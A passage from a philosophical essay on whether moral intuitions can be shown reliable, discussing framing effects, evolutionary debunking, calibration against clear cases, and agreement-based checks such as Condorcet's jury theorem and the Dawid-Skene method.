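Demaree-Cotton accepts that framing changes some answers but denies that it changes enough to make moral intuition unreliable. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man called Nick lies about a defect to sell his car. People rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% thought lying to the friend was worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined 22% of the answers and that the other 78% would have been the same either way. Across the studies she reviews, an average of about 80% of answers would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a 45% chance of error is too high for justification, and Demaree-Cotton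 thinks a 20% chance may be acceptable.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't tell us how many individuals would have changed their minds. In Nick's case, 22% is only the minimum. Some people might have moved in the opposite direction and canceled out others, so the figures are consistent with up to 46% changing their answer.

A more basic problem is that an answer can be steady and wrong. On the interpretation most favorable to Demaree-Cotton, exactly 22 people in 100 would change their answer with the order. Then 66 would always say that lying to the friend is worse, and 12 would never say so. If half the people see each order, the 22 will be right half the time, whatever the truth is. So 66 + 11 = 77 people in 100 answer correctly if lying to the friend really is worse, but only 12 + 11 = 23 do if it isn't. Steadiness is 78% in both cases, so we can't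 learn from the experiment which answer is correct.

So the reply defeats the claim that framing effects *show* a high rate of error, but it doesn't establish a high rate of accuracy. McDonald and colleagues, arguing from the other side, similarly concede that psychology can reveal that moral judgments are unreliable but can't show that they are reliable. They add that we should tolerate more or less unreliability depending on what is at stake, since a mistake about a friend may end the friendship, while a mistake about an imaginary boxcar has no consequences.

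In real life, several influences may also act at once. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgment, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton considers this worry but knew of no research on how such influences combine. She also points out that a 20% average could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are swayed all the time. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthen the case against *some* of our moral judgments.

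Some of the errors may not be moral. Thomas (2008), in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions*, argues that framing often works by changing what people believe about the facts of a case, such as its likely consequences. For example, someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better than it is. We can correct a mistake like that by making the facts clear, without consulting any moral intuition. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this misreading explains their results. If it did, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem people saw as on the first, but the second answers were closer to an even split.

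### The argument from evolution

Street's evolutionary argument gives a different reason for doubt. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, she thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection had led us to them, and she takes this as a reason to reject moral realism. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, restates the argument in a form that shows what a check would contribute:

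1. We have good reason to think that natural selection shaped our moral sense mainly for something other than finding moral truths, namely cooperation.
2. If so, and if moral realism is true, the independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, unless we can confirm its reliability in some other way that isn't open to similar doubts.
3. We can't.
4. If the independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs aren't justified.
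5. So if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs aren't justified.

In this argument, the suspicious history of our moral intuitions is supposed to supply the reason for doubting them. Step 3, the calibration critics' complaint that we have no independent check, adds only that we can't answer that doubt. The argument fails for eyesight at step 1, because an animal that sees food and predators accurately is more likely to survive.

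Step 2 is open to dispute. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, points out that we can often explain a belief without assuming that it is true, even though the belief is sensitive to the truth. The idea is close to Killoren's Fork Model. If unwanted agony both makes Jones's act of torture wrong and leads me to judge it wrong, then I wouldn't have judged the act wrong if it hadn't been wrong.

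Koon would reply that we aren't allowed to assume this about agony. Step 4 comes from *calibrationism*, which in its usual form is the principle that people should match their confidence in a judgment to how reliable they should expect to be. If Anna's evidence suggests that she gets 60% of such questions right, she should be about 60% confident in her answer. She must also estimate her reliability without using the judgments in dispute. The principle's name is closer to the psychologists' use of the word, and the principle doesn't require anyone to have calibrated anything.

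In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) describes a drug that impairs mathematical reasoning. Someone who learns she has taken it should set aside her mathematical beliefs when deciding how to respond, but she can still use what she knows about drugs and psychology. She can't show that her reasoning is unimpaired by redoing her sums, just as Roxanne couldn't test her gauge by reading it. By the same rule, realists can't defend moral intuition by assuming that agony is bad or that well-being is good.

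### Whether anything is left to judge from

Katia Vavova, whose reply Koon reports, argues that this rule defeats the debunkers too. They want to show that we are unreliable about morality without assuming anything about what morality is like, which she thinks is impossible. Suppose evolution made us believe that we should look after our children. Evolution led us to the truth if morality requires people to care for those who depend on them, but it may have led us away from the truth if morality requires something unrelated. A person who has set aside every moral belief can't tell which is more likely.

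Koon answers that we can sometimes tell that beliefs are unreliable even if we know almost nothing about their subject. If you learned that a roulette wheel had picked your beliefs about something, you wouldn't need to study the subject to know you should stop trusting them. Koon argues that the evolution of our moral sense resembles roulette in important ways.

The comparison to a roulette wheel is useful, but a wheel picks beliefs without any pattern, whereas selection favored beliefs that helped people cooperate. Whether those beliefs are more accurate than random ones depends on whether morality has much to do with cooperation, and we aren't supposed to assume anything about that. We may be left with no idea how accurate our moral intuitions are, but that is different from having evidence of error. If debunkers say this ignorance is enough to remove justification, they are again demanding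 advance proof of reliability, and they no longer need evolution to make their argument.

Koon also relies on a story about aliens who feel that they must not enter certain forests. Human scientists discover that the ground there was once radioactive and caused mutations, so evolution gave the aliens an aversion that they experience as a moral duty. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn this, they are no longer justified in believing that the forests are forbidden. Most readers will probably agree, but they may be using their own moral beliefs to recognize the mistake, since they don't share the aliens' intuition and already think there is nothing wrong with walking into a harmless forest.

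Framing effects, too, count as evidence of error only if we keep some moral beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are troubling because we assume that whether it is right to divert the boxcar doesn't depend on which case a person read first. This assumption is very weak, and McDonald and colleagues rely on factors that both sides accept as irrelevant. But someone who had set aside every view about what matters morally couldn't assume even that the order of the cases is irrelevant.

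So the evidence supports doubt about particular kinds of moral intuition much better than it supports doubt about all of them. It gives good reason to doubt intuitions about Switch and about choices between a certain number of deaths and a gamble. Intuitions about Push are steadier. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Alex Wiegmann and colleagues in which 32% of people said that the trolley should not be turned when the most acceptable case came first, and 68% when the least acceptable case did. For pushing a man off a footbridge, the figures were 76% and 80%. Each group had only 25 people, and she is wrong to call such verdicts immune to order, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a small effect on Push. But both studies found that order affected Switch more than Push.

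Research on judgments outside ethics suggests that framing matters less when people have strong views, and Demaree-Cotton expects the same of everyday moral questions. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, for instance, is probably right to insist that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. Transplant is less clear. The usual verdict may be about as stable as the one on Push, since the surgeon would use the young man's body to save the five, as the person in Push uses the hiker's. A utilitarian could accept that both verdicts are stable and still hold that most people are wrong about both cases.

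## Checking hard cases against clear ones

If intuitions about torturing a child are steadier than intuitions about Transplant, we might be able to use the first kind to test the second. *Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues, 2012) describes a general procedure for this, the extrapolative calibration mentioned earlier.

The procedure has three steps. First, we choose some of the source's outputs that we already have reason to trust. Weinberg and colleagues call these a *partial certified basis*, partial because it leaves out the cases we want to learn about. Second, we explain how the source produces those outputs. They call this explanation a *theory of the instrument*. Third, we extend our trust to other outputs that the source produces in the same way.

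Suppose a mercury thermometer reads correctly in melting ice and in steam. Mercury expands almost evenly as it warms, so we can also trust the thermometer at 50 °C, where nobody has tested it, and probably at 150 °C. But we shouldn't trust it at −60 °C, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. The tests in ice and steam didn't reveal this limit, which we know only because we know something about mercury.

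Irikefe points out that this procedure lets philosophers use some intuitions to calibrate others, which Cummins's conditions forbid. That makes calibration easier, but the result isn't an independent check unless someone has confirmed the first set of intuitions in another way.

### Five places to start

Weinberg and colleagues considered five sets of intuitions that philosophers might start from: ordinary intuitions, intuitions that everyone shares, intuitions that follow careful reflection, experts' intuitions, and especially clear or forceful intuitions. They thought none of the five would work at present.

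Ordinary intuitions are about everyday matters, such as whether it was kind of a neighbor to visit someone in hospital. Irikefe writes that Weinberg and colleagues objected to starting with these intuitions on the grounds that we have no theory of the instrument, not even a rough folk theory, that would let us extend our trust from them to the intuitions philosophers rely on.

The reflective, expert and forceful sets have the opposite problem. If we knew why careful thought improves moral judgment, the explanation would probably apply to Transplant as well as to the hospital visit. But we would first need grounds for trusting the intuitions in these sets, and Weinberg and colleagues thought we lacked such grounds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments support this, since neither expertise nor a pause for reflection made people's answers steadier. A forceful intuition can also be false, like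 the intuition in mathematics that every description defines a set.

Irikefe sets aside the intuitions that everyone shares, because he can hardly think of a philosophical case on which literally everyone agrees.

### From cruelty to aid

A moral example shows what the second and third steps would involve. We start by treating as correct the judgment that it is wrong to make dogs fight for fun. Suppose we then find that most people who see nothing wrong with dogfights make money from them, have never looked closely at an injured dog, or formed their opinion in the excitement of a crowd, and that many of them change their minds after they stop betting and spend a week at an animal hospital. We might conclude that people judge suffering well when they know what happens to the victim, have it clearly in mind, gain nothing from the answer and aren't in a hurry.

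One disputed case concerns aid. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) asked people how wrong it would be for a man called Benjamin to buy a car rather than donate any of the money. Most people who think he does nothing wrong also buy things they don't need, so they gain from that answer, and they have probably never met anyone the money would have helped. People misjudged the dogfights under the same conditions, so the procedure seems to count against this judgment. If more people condemned Benjamin after learning about one of the victims in detail, that would seem to count against it too.

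The first step assumes that dogfighting is wrong, which few readers will dispute. It is more controversial to assume that distance from the victim is a source of error. Someone who thinks we owe more to people close to us will say that a weaker sense of duty towards distant strangers is accurate, and that the detailed story distorts it. A dogfight is just as wrong on another continent, but this doesn't answer her objection. The people who run a dogfight cause suffering, while Benjamin fails to relieve it, and she may think that distance matters only when someone fails to relieve suffering. To extend our trust from dogfights to Benjamin, we have to assume that she is wrong about this.

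The procedure is even less helpful in cases about killing. In Transplant, we could tell people to keep the victim clearly in mind, but they would need to know whether we meant the young man or the five patients. Much of the disagreement between utilitarians and their critics is about whether the five would be victims of the surgeon's refusal.

We can see that mercury has frozen. We can also observe that people give different answers when a victim is far away, but we can't observe which answers are wrong.

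### Ordinary skills and unusual cases

Irikefe thinks Weinberg and colleagues overlooked a theory he calls *epistemological continuity*, the claim that we judge philosophers' cases with the same abilities we use in everyday life. Timothy Williamson argues that humans didn't evolve to do philosophy, so it would be suspicious if philosophers needed a special faculty for it. The theory's defenders disagree about which everyday abilities are involved. Williamson emphasizes our ability to imagine what would be true if things were different, and Jennifer Nagel emphasizes our ability to tell what other people know and feel. Irikefe emphasizes a skill we learn from other people, recognizing which facts count for or against an act, such as its cruelty.

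Irikefe would extend our trust only to cases with *mundane realism*, meaning they could easily happen in the world as it is. Such cases can be rare. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to win. By contrast, a teleporter that turned one person into two would require different laws of biology and physics. Irikefe compares us to ordinary chess players, who can make sense of a position they have never seen because the board and pieces are the same.

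Edouard Machery accepts a good deal of this. In a blog post about his book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he argues that a judgment about a philosopher's case is no different in kind from a judgment about a newspaper story. But he thinks that these ordinary judgments become unreliable in the cases philosophers use. Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, lists the three features of the cases that Machery mainly blames:

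1. They are unusual.
2. They separate properties that usually go together.
3. It is hard to separate the details that matter from those that don't.

The second feature seems the most important for ethics. Violence usually does more harm than good, but in Push it saves four more lives than it takes. Someone who condemns the push might be responding to what violence is usually like.

According to the LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017), Machery thinks philosophers can't avoid such cases, because they need to tell rival theories apart and those theories agree about everyday cases. That agreement causes a problem for the whole procedure. A utilitarian condemns dogfights because the suffering outweighs the fun, and her critics condemn them because it is wrong to treat animals that way. Our intuitions would give the trusted answer about dogfights if they followed either principle, so their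 success there can't show which one they follow or whether they will be accurate in Push. In the same way, a mercury thermometer and one filled with toluene, which freezes at about −95 °C, can both pass tests in ice and steam, but only the toluene one works at −60 °C.

Cappelen objects that unusual cases can be very easy. Nobody has seen an orange elephant, but if one is in a room and seven more walk in, we know that there are eight. Machery replies that the elephants' color isn't relevant to counting them. Cappelen answers that it is relevant if the question is how many orange elephants there are, and that question is still easy. This is a good objection to the claim that unusualness alone makes us unreliable. It is less convincing against the worry about Push, because our reaction to violence may depend on its usual effects, while nobody's ability to count elephants depends on their usual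 color.

Switch is a problem for Irikefe's test too. A runaway boxcar could easily happen, but people's verdicts on Switch changed with the order of the cases more than their verdicts on Push or Drop did. Irikefe allows for such results by treating realism as a rule of thumb and relying on experiments to settle whether a case produces reliable judgments. But these experiments measure whether people's answers stay the same, and steady answers can be wrong. Also, the cases he says have produced stable judgments in experiments are about knowledge and the reference of names rather than right and wrong.

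It would help if we could tell when a case is beyond our abilities. Weinberg argued in 2007 that a good source of evidence should come with signs of this kind, according to Perrin's *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*. For instance, we usually notice when a room is too dark to see well. Perrin replies that philosophers also notice when their intuitions are unclear. Sometimes they do, but the philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they had stable opinions about these cases showed order effects as large as anyone's.

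### Whether reality corrects everyday judgments

Baz rejects the continuity claim. He thinks "the feedback of reality" reaches what we say in everyday life but not our answers about invented cases. In his view, the commitments we take on when we talk to each other make what we say more likely to be intelligible, relevant and helpful. Whether our answers about invented cases are true is not his main concern. He says the morality in the work of philosophers who judge such cases is that of "the moralizer".

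Baz gives an example from an experiment by Joshua Knobe, in which participants judge whether the chairman of a company harmed the environment intentionally. He sees no reason to expect people who say yes to treat a real chairman any differently from people who say no.

In ethics, though, it is unclear what everyday feedback would correct. Suppose I tell a friend that she ought to tell her father how ill he is, and the news devastates him. I learn that I was wrong about how he would take it. My friend may also complain that I gave her bad advice, but that is another moral judgment. In Gilead, someone who said that women ought to be free would get plenty of feedback, and nearly all of it would push them away from the truth. So everyday moral judgments may get more feedback than judgments about Transplant without being any more accurate.

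Irikefe is willing to concede that there may be no moral facts for anyone to encounter. He replies that encountering facts isn't an infallible check on perception, as the survey about inauguration crowds showed. That still leaves perception with a fallible check, which is better than none.

### What the correlations show

Irikefe's other reply to Baz relies on the first study in Kahane and colleagues' paper. That study linked leniency about business misconduct with endorsing killings that save more lives, but the correlation was 0.25, so each measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The 194 participants also completed a questionnaire on psychopathic traits, with items such as "I am not concerned about the losers."

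People with more psychopathic traits were more likely to endorse the killings (0.29) and much more likely to excuse the misconduct (0.58). When Kahane and colleagues controlled for these traits, the correlation between endorsing the killings and excusing the misconduct was no longer statistically significant, but people who rated the killings as less wrong were still slightly more lenient about the business misconduct.

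The business items were only descriptions, but another study in the same paper measured behavior. Kahane and colleagues offered 232 people a bonus of up to a dollar and let them give some or all of it to a charity that fights disease and poverty. The amount they gave had no significant relationship to their answers about killing or to their answers to another set of dilemmas, several of which were about giving money away. The researchers suggest that the sums may have been too small to reveal a connection, since 41% of people gave nothing. Even so, the result is closer to what Baz predicted than to what Irikefe's argument requires.

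A stronger connection with behavior or character still wouldn't show which judgments were accurate. The researchers calculated the correlations from people's answers and questionnaire scores, so the figure of 0.25 would be the same whether the killings were right or wrong. To conclude that the killings are wrong because callous people favor them, we would have to assume that callous people judge such cases badly. That may be true, but Kahane and colleagues note that egoists and utilitarians both weigh costs against benefits and dismiss many conventional rules. A selfish person could therefore reach the right answer for a bad reason. Kahane and colleagues themselves argue that people who endorse these killings aren't generally motivated by an impartial concern for everyone's good.

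### Mistakes the procedure can catch

Comparing hard cases with clear ones can still expose some mistakes. If someone condemns dogfights because of the dogs' pain but sees nothing wrong with equally painful bullfights, she has to find a relevant difference or change one of her judgments.

Checking hard cases against clear ones can also expose hasty judgments. Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, describes two people looking at the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines seem to slope. The first glances at the picture and says the lines aren't parallel. The second suspects a trick, compares each line with the next from end to end, and finds that they are parallel, even though they still look crooked. Someone who answers a moral question too quickly may likewise have misread the story or forgotten one of the people in it, and rereading it can correct this. But if she has the facts right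 and the act still seems wrong, she has no check like comparing the lines.

Bias is harder to identify. In their second study, Kahane and colleagues gave 283 people eight dilemmas about whether to kill someone for the benefit of others. In four of them, the killing would also benefit the person deciding. In one of these, you can save yourself and others from enemy soldiers only by smothering your crying baby. People endorsed the killing more often when they would benefit. The average score was 1.50, compared with 1.40 when they would not. If the researchers scored each refusal as 1 and each endorsement as 2, people endorsed the killing 50% of the time in the first set and 40% in the second. The two sets used different stories, which might explain part of the gap.

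This looks like bias if a person's own survival doesn't make it more permissible to kill someone else. Most people would probably accept that premise, but an ethical egoist wouldn't. *Sidetracked by trolleys*, a paper on the same kind of dilemma, reports that verdicts also depend on whether the people involved are compatriots or foreigners, and whether they are relatives or strangers. Many people who would call the effect of nationality a prejudice think that family ties matter morally. We need a view about what matters morally before we can say which of these effects are biases.

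### Mistakes that the clear cases share

Even if a check showed that moral intuitions are highly accurate, philosophers might not be able to use them to identify the true moral theory. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, imagines a device that is right about 95% of chemical samples. Suppose that moral intuitions are equally accurate, that their errors in different cases are independent, and that we use them to judge 15 cases. Suppose also that each possible combination of verdicts has one corresponding theory, and that all the theories start out equally likely. The theory that matches all 15 intuitions is then true only if all 15 are correct, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Judging the same cases again wouldn't help if each case always produced the same intuition.

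The procedure is least useful when the clear cases are themselves wrong. *The Reliability of Case Judgments*, a post on a philosophy blog, notes that our first concept of a fish may lead us to misclassify dolphins. If we used dolphins as a clear case of fish, we would find that people recognize them easily in good light, and might then trust the same people about porpoises. Biologists can correct the mistake by examining the animals, but someone who only thinks about the concept has just her original beliefs to work with.

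Philosophers in a slave-owning society could make the same kind of mistake in ethics. They might take it as obvious that helping a slave to escape is theft, and might find that calm, well-informed people who own no slaves give this answer more consistently than people who have just met a runaway. They would conclude that sympathy distorts judgments about property, and discount it in harder cases, such as whether to hide a runaway child.

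People who thought slavery was acceptable might discover their mistake if they also thought it obviously cruel to take a child from her mother, since slave owners often did so. But if they made an exception for slaves in their other clear judgments, they could compare all their judgments and find nothing wrong.

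## Agreement and expertise as checks

A visitor from a society without slaves might have noticed the mistake that the slave owners couldn't find by comparing their own judgments. The visitor's objection would still be a moral judgment, so it couldn't be an independent check on moral intuition as a whole. But agreement can be evidence even if nobody has tested any of the people who agree, as it was with the mercury and platinum thermometers.

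Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, describes a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two say the getaway car's license number was X78 41A, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses must be wrong, but the detective can still be fairly confident in X78 41A, because two people who misread a license plate would rarely make the same mistake.

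Huemer uses the example to answer Sharon Street. In a passage he quotes, she compares moral reflection to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". He replies that even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, we might be able to pick them out, because the accurate ones would fit together and most of the others wouldn't fit with anything.

The detective's reasoning works only if the witnesses do better than chance and haven't colluded. Huemer notes that witnesses can do better than chance without being right more than half the time. That is true of license plates because there are so many possible wrong numbers. But the question whether the surgeon may operate has only two answers, so any two people who get it wrong will agree with each other, and random guesses would be right half the time.

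The second condition is harder to meet. Huemer's reply to Street works only if false intuitions err in many different directions. Yet he also says that self-interest, culture and evolution each bias our intuitions in a predictable direction. False intuitions with the same cause could then be as consistent with each other as true ones are.

### Condorcet's result

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known theorem about agreement in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. The theorem assumes that each member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is greater than one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. Condorcet proved that, under these conditions, the majority becomes more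 likely to be right as the group grows, with its chance of being right approaching certainty.

For nine judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right if at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9

Here C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

| Each judge is right | The majority of nine is right |
|---|---|
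| 60% of the time | 73% of the time |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% |

When judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, their majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each is usually right, and less accurate if each is usually wrong. But if eight of nine judges copy the ninth, who is right 60% of the time, the vote will be unanimous and still right only 60% of the time.

The survey on Transplant shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose all 508 people judged independently and each had a 60% chance of being right. Each vote would then favor its own answer by 1.5 to 1. Since 421 people refused to operate and 87 didn't, a margin of 334, someone who began with no opinion should put the odds that operating is wrong at 1.5³³⁴ to 1, or more than 10⁵⁸ to 1. If each person had a 40% chance of being right, the same odds would favor operating. A web survey shouldn't make anyone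 that confident in either answer, so the assumptions can't be right.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. It can fail even when people vote in secret or have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people who don't influence each other may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room, and any of these can lead them to make the same mistake.

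Suppose a society's upbringing is a common cause of its members' moral judgments. There is a 70% chance that the upbringing is good, in which case each person is right about a moral question 80% of the time. If it is bad, each person is right only 20% of the time. One person then has a 62% chance of being right, and a majority of nine has a 69% chance. A majority of a million still has only a 70% chance, because it will almost certainly be wrong if the upbringing was bad.

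### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Statisticians can learn more from agreement than they could from a vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often each person who compiles patients' records makes mistakes, even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

In the simplest case, three equally accurate judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If each pair agrees on 82% of the questions, and p is the judges' accuracy, then

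p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82

This is true if p is 0.9, since 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. It is equally true if p is 0.1.

The method also works when some judges are better than others. Suppose A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Let a be twice A's accuracy minus 1, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right, and define b and c in the same way. A and B should agree on a share (1 + ab)/2 of the questions, so ab = 0.48. Likewise, ac = 0.32 and bc = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64, so a is either 0.8 or −0.8. A, B and C are therefore right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, or else 10%, 20% and 30%.

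*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the method and settles the ambiguity by assuming that more than half of the judges do better than chance. The judges are computer programs that sort items into categories. The assumption is usually safe for such programs, or for doctors, because people have tested similar programs and doctors elsewhere.

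If we applied the method to moral judgments, we would have to assume that most people do better than chance, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, believes that moral intuition does better than chance, but he doesn't argue for this.

Even if we could rule out the lower figures, we would still need to know what the judges were right about. Suppose three people grew up in the same church, and each remembers its moral teaching correctly 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so each pair will agree on 82% of moral questions. The method will correctly estimate that they are 90% accurate about their church's teaching, but that teaching may be mistaken.

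*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) describes judges who respond to a hidden common factor instead of directly to the correct answer. In general, different versions of this model fit the same data, including one in which the hidden factor *is* the correct answer. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) gives advisers who haven't communicated with each other as an example of nearly independent judges, but the three churchgoers may never have communicated either.

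### Looking for independence in ethics

Agreement between very different traditions might be better evidence. If the same moral belief is common in societies with different religions, laws and ways of life, no single religion or legal system can explain it. Huemer advises against relying on intuitions that few people share, intuitions that are specific to our own culture, or intuitions that our own society's practices are good and those of other societies are bad.

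But all human traditions share an evolutionary history. Huemer gives two examples of beliefs that natural selection would have favored whether or not they are true: that we owe much more to our own children than to strangers, and that human interests matter far more than those of animals. Finding these beliefs in one more tradition adds little evidence that they are true. Huemer thinks we should distrust them, especially if they don't fit with our other intuitions. He has more trust in formal intuitions, such as that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. These don't obviously serve anyone's interests, but they don't help decide cases like the surgeon's.

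Traditions have disagreed on many questions. Killoren says that intuitions about infanticide, slavery and the roles of men and women vary radically between cultures. He also mentions Richard Brandt's 1954 report that Hopi children tortured their pet birds and that neither they nor their elders seemed to think it wrong. Brandt couldn't explain this by a disagreement about the facts, since the Hopi seemed fully aware that birds feel pain.

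Agreement among traditions isn't always reassuring. Killoren considers the possibility that most people who have ever lived would have found slavery acceptable. He doubts that anyone could verify this, partly because the population has grown so much since opposition to slavery became common. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, adds that the surviving opinions are mostly those of powerful people, who were the most likely to profit from slavery. In the parts of the Americas where slavery was practiced, slaves often outnumbered everyone else, but the surviving books mostly record the opinions of people who weren't slaves.

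Huemer's advice doesn't settle this case. If everyone followed it, an early opponent of slavery would distrust her intuition because few people shared it, and her neighbors would distrust theirs because those intuitions favored their own society's practice.

Agreement can also result from dissenters disappearing. Killoren imagines a tribe in which a disease kills everyone who has the intuition that slavery is wrong. A visitor, Lisa, finds that all the survivors think slavery is permissible. She should give their agreement little or no weight, because she would have found the same thing even if 99% of the tribe had thought slavery was wrong before the disease arrived. Lisa's own tribe suffered from a disease with the opposite effect, so by the same reasoning she learns nothing from everyone at home agreeing with her. A culture that exiles its critics, or just doesn't publish them, could produce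 unanimity in a similar way.

Another sign of independence is that people reach a moral conclusion against their own interests. A slave owner's judgment that slavery is wrong is better evidence than a slave owner's judgment that it is fine, because greed can't explain the first judgment. Sherman admits that we have no independent check to show that money distorts moral judgment, but we know that it distorts judgment about other things. It is reasonable to infer that it distorts moral judgment too, and this inference doesn't require us to assume that slavery is wrong.

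But a belief can go against someone's interests and still come from a bad source. A woman in Gilead who thinks that women ought to obey men gains nothing from believing it, and the obvious explanation is that she was taught to. The test also doesn't help much with Transplant. If you were equally likely to be any of the six people in the story, you would be more likely to survive if the surgeon operated, so self-interest doesn't obviously explain why most people say the surgeon shouldn't. But a crude rule about doctors that they all learned might still explain it.

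Sherman sees some merit in views that survive comparison with the alternatives. Someone who refuses to consider that she might be wrong will almost certainly keep any mistakes she has made. If a belief has faced generations of hostile critics, its defenders have probably at least noticed its contradictions and factual errors.

How much surviving criticism adds to the evidence for a view depends on where the critics got their premises. If they share an assumption with the people they are criticizing, they are unlikely to attack it, which is Street's point about contaminated tools. Too many views also survive criticism. Utilitarians and their opponents have criticized each other for more than two centuries, and both still have able defenders, though they can't both be right about the surgeon.

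Sherman says that in recent generations people have tended to converge on reformers' views about the equality of men and women. This is more like what we would expect if criticism led people towards the truth. But reformers in one country read the books of reformers in another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently. Sherman relies more on the claim that resistance to change is a familiar source of error, while people seem to have no equally common bias towards new moral ideas.

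### Finding the experts

If some people are especially good at moral questions, we could ask them instead of counting votes. We identify good weather forecasters by comparing their forecasts with rain gauge readings, which forecasters can agree on even when their forecasts differ. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we have nothing like this for ethics. According to Sherman, she said that we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", that would tell us who gets moral questions right. She allowed that moral experts could exist, and even that you might be one, but thought we can't identify them.

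In her view, the usual credentials don't help. Philosophers have studied moral questions at length without reaching agreement. One could argue just as plausibly that the best moral training is to grow up among virtuous people who spend little time on arguments. Philosophers' answers to trolley cases are also no steadier than other people's, which doesn't support their claim to expertise.

McGrath concluded that on hotly disputed moral questions, we have no more reason to suspect our opponents of error than to suspect ourselves. Sherman thinks this has awkward consequences if we should also give equal weight to the opinions of people who are as likely as we are to be right. For example, he tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with cloning humans, but a large majority of Americans in a Gallup poll said it is wrong. If he gave each of their opinions the same weight as his own,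 he would have to become highly confident that cloning is inherently wrong, just because so many people say so.

Sherman replies that we can find reasons to distrust some people without first finding experts. McGrath later accepted that opponents of slavery had good reason to think they were better placed to judge it than its defenders, because the profits of the slave trade had probably skewed the defenders' judgment. Sherman looks for other disadvantages that nearly everyone would recognize, including the people who have them. He suggests dogmatism, attachment to the status quo, and mistakes that people seldom catch without training, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports one's existing view. He says we should then ask what most people without these disadvantages believe, and he thinks they mostly favor same-sex marriage and the equality of women.

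Sherman's reply to McGrath is the most practical one, because both sides can agree on which faults disqualify someone before they know who has them. But Sherman offers no survey of the people who remain, and he describes some of his claims about them as impressions. Even if he is right about what they think, many of them may have learned it at similar universities, so we would still have to ask whether they judged independently.

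McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, raised a different problem about experts. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, state it as an argument:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, there should be nothing suspicious about believing what they say.
3. Relying entirely on someone else's moral opinion does seem suspicious.
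4. So moral realism is false.

In their example, it seems fine for Luc to believe Sarah, who knows geography, when he asks where Tartu is and she says Estonia, but it seems odd for John to believe that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie told him so. McGrath limits the argument to cases in which neither person knows more of the relevant facts than the other, or is more biased, tired or drunk.

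Davia and Palmira reply that these limits make John and Stephanie equals. It would be strange for John to defer to someone no better placed to judge than he is, whatever the subject, so the oddity isn't evidence of anything special about ethics. Stephanie might seem better placed if she had further evidence about morality itself. But they say McGrath can't assume Stephanie has such evidence, because there would then be objective moral facts, which McGrath's argument is meant to cast doubt on.

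That last step seems mistaken. Someone who wants to refute realism can assume it for the sake of argument and ask what would follow. If there were moral facts that are hard to see, some people might see them better than others who were equally clever and well informed, just as some people have a better ear for music. Stephanie could then be an expert after all, and McGrath's question would arise again.

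McGrath favors the explanation that deferring seems odd because we want to understand why an act is right as well as to do it, and taking somebody's word for it doesn't give us that understanding. Davia and Palmira object that deferring would still seem odd if a surgeon were going to erase your memory of your reasoning, leaving you without that understanding whether or not you deferred.

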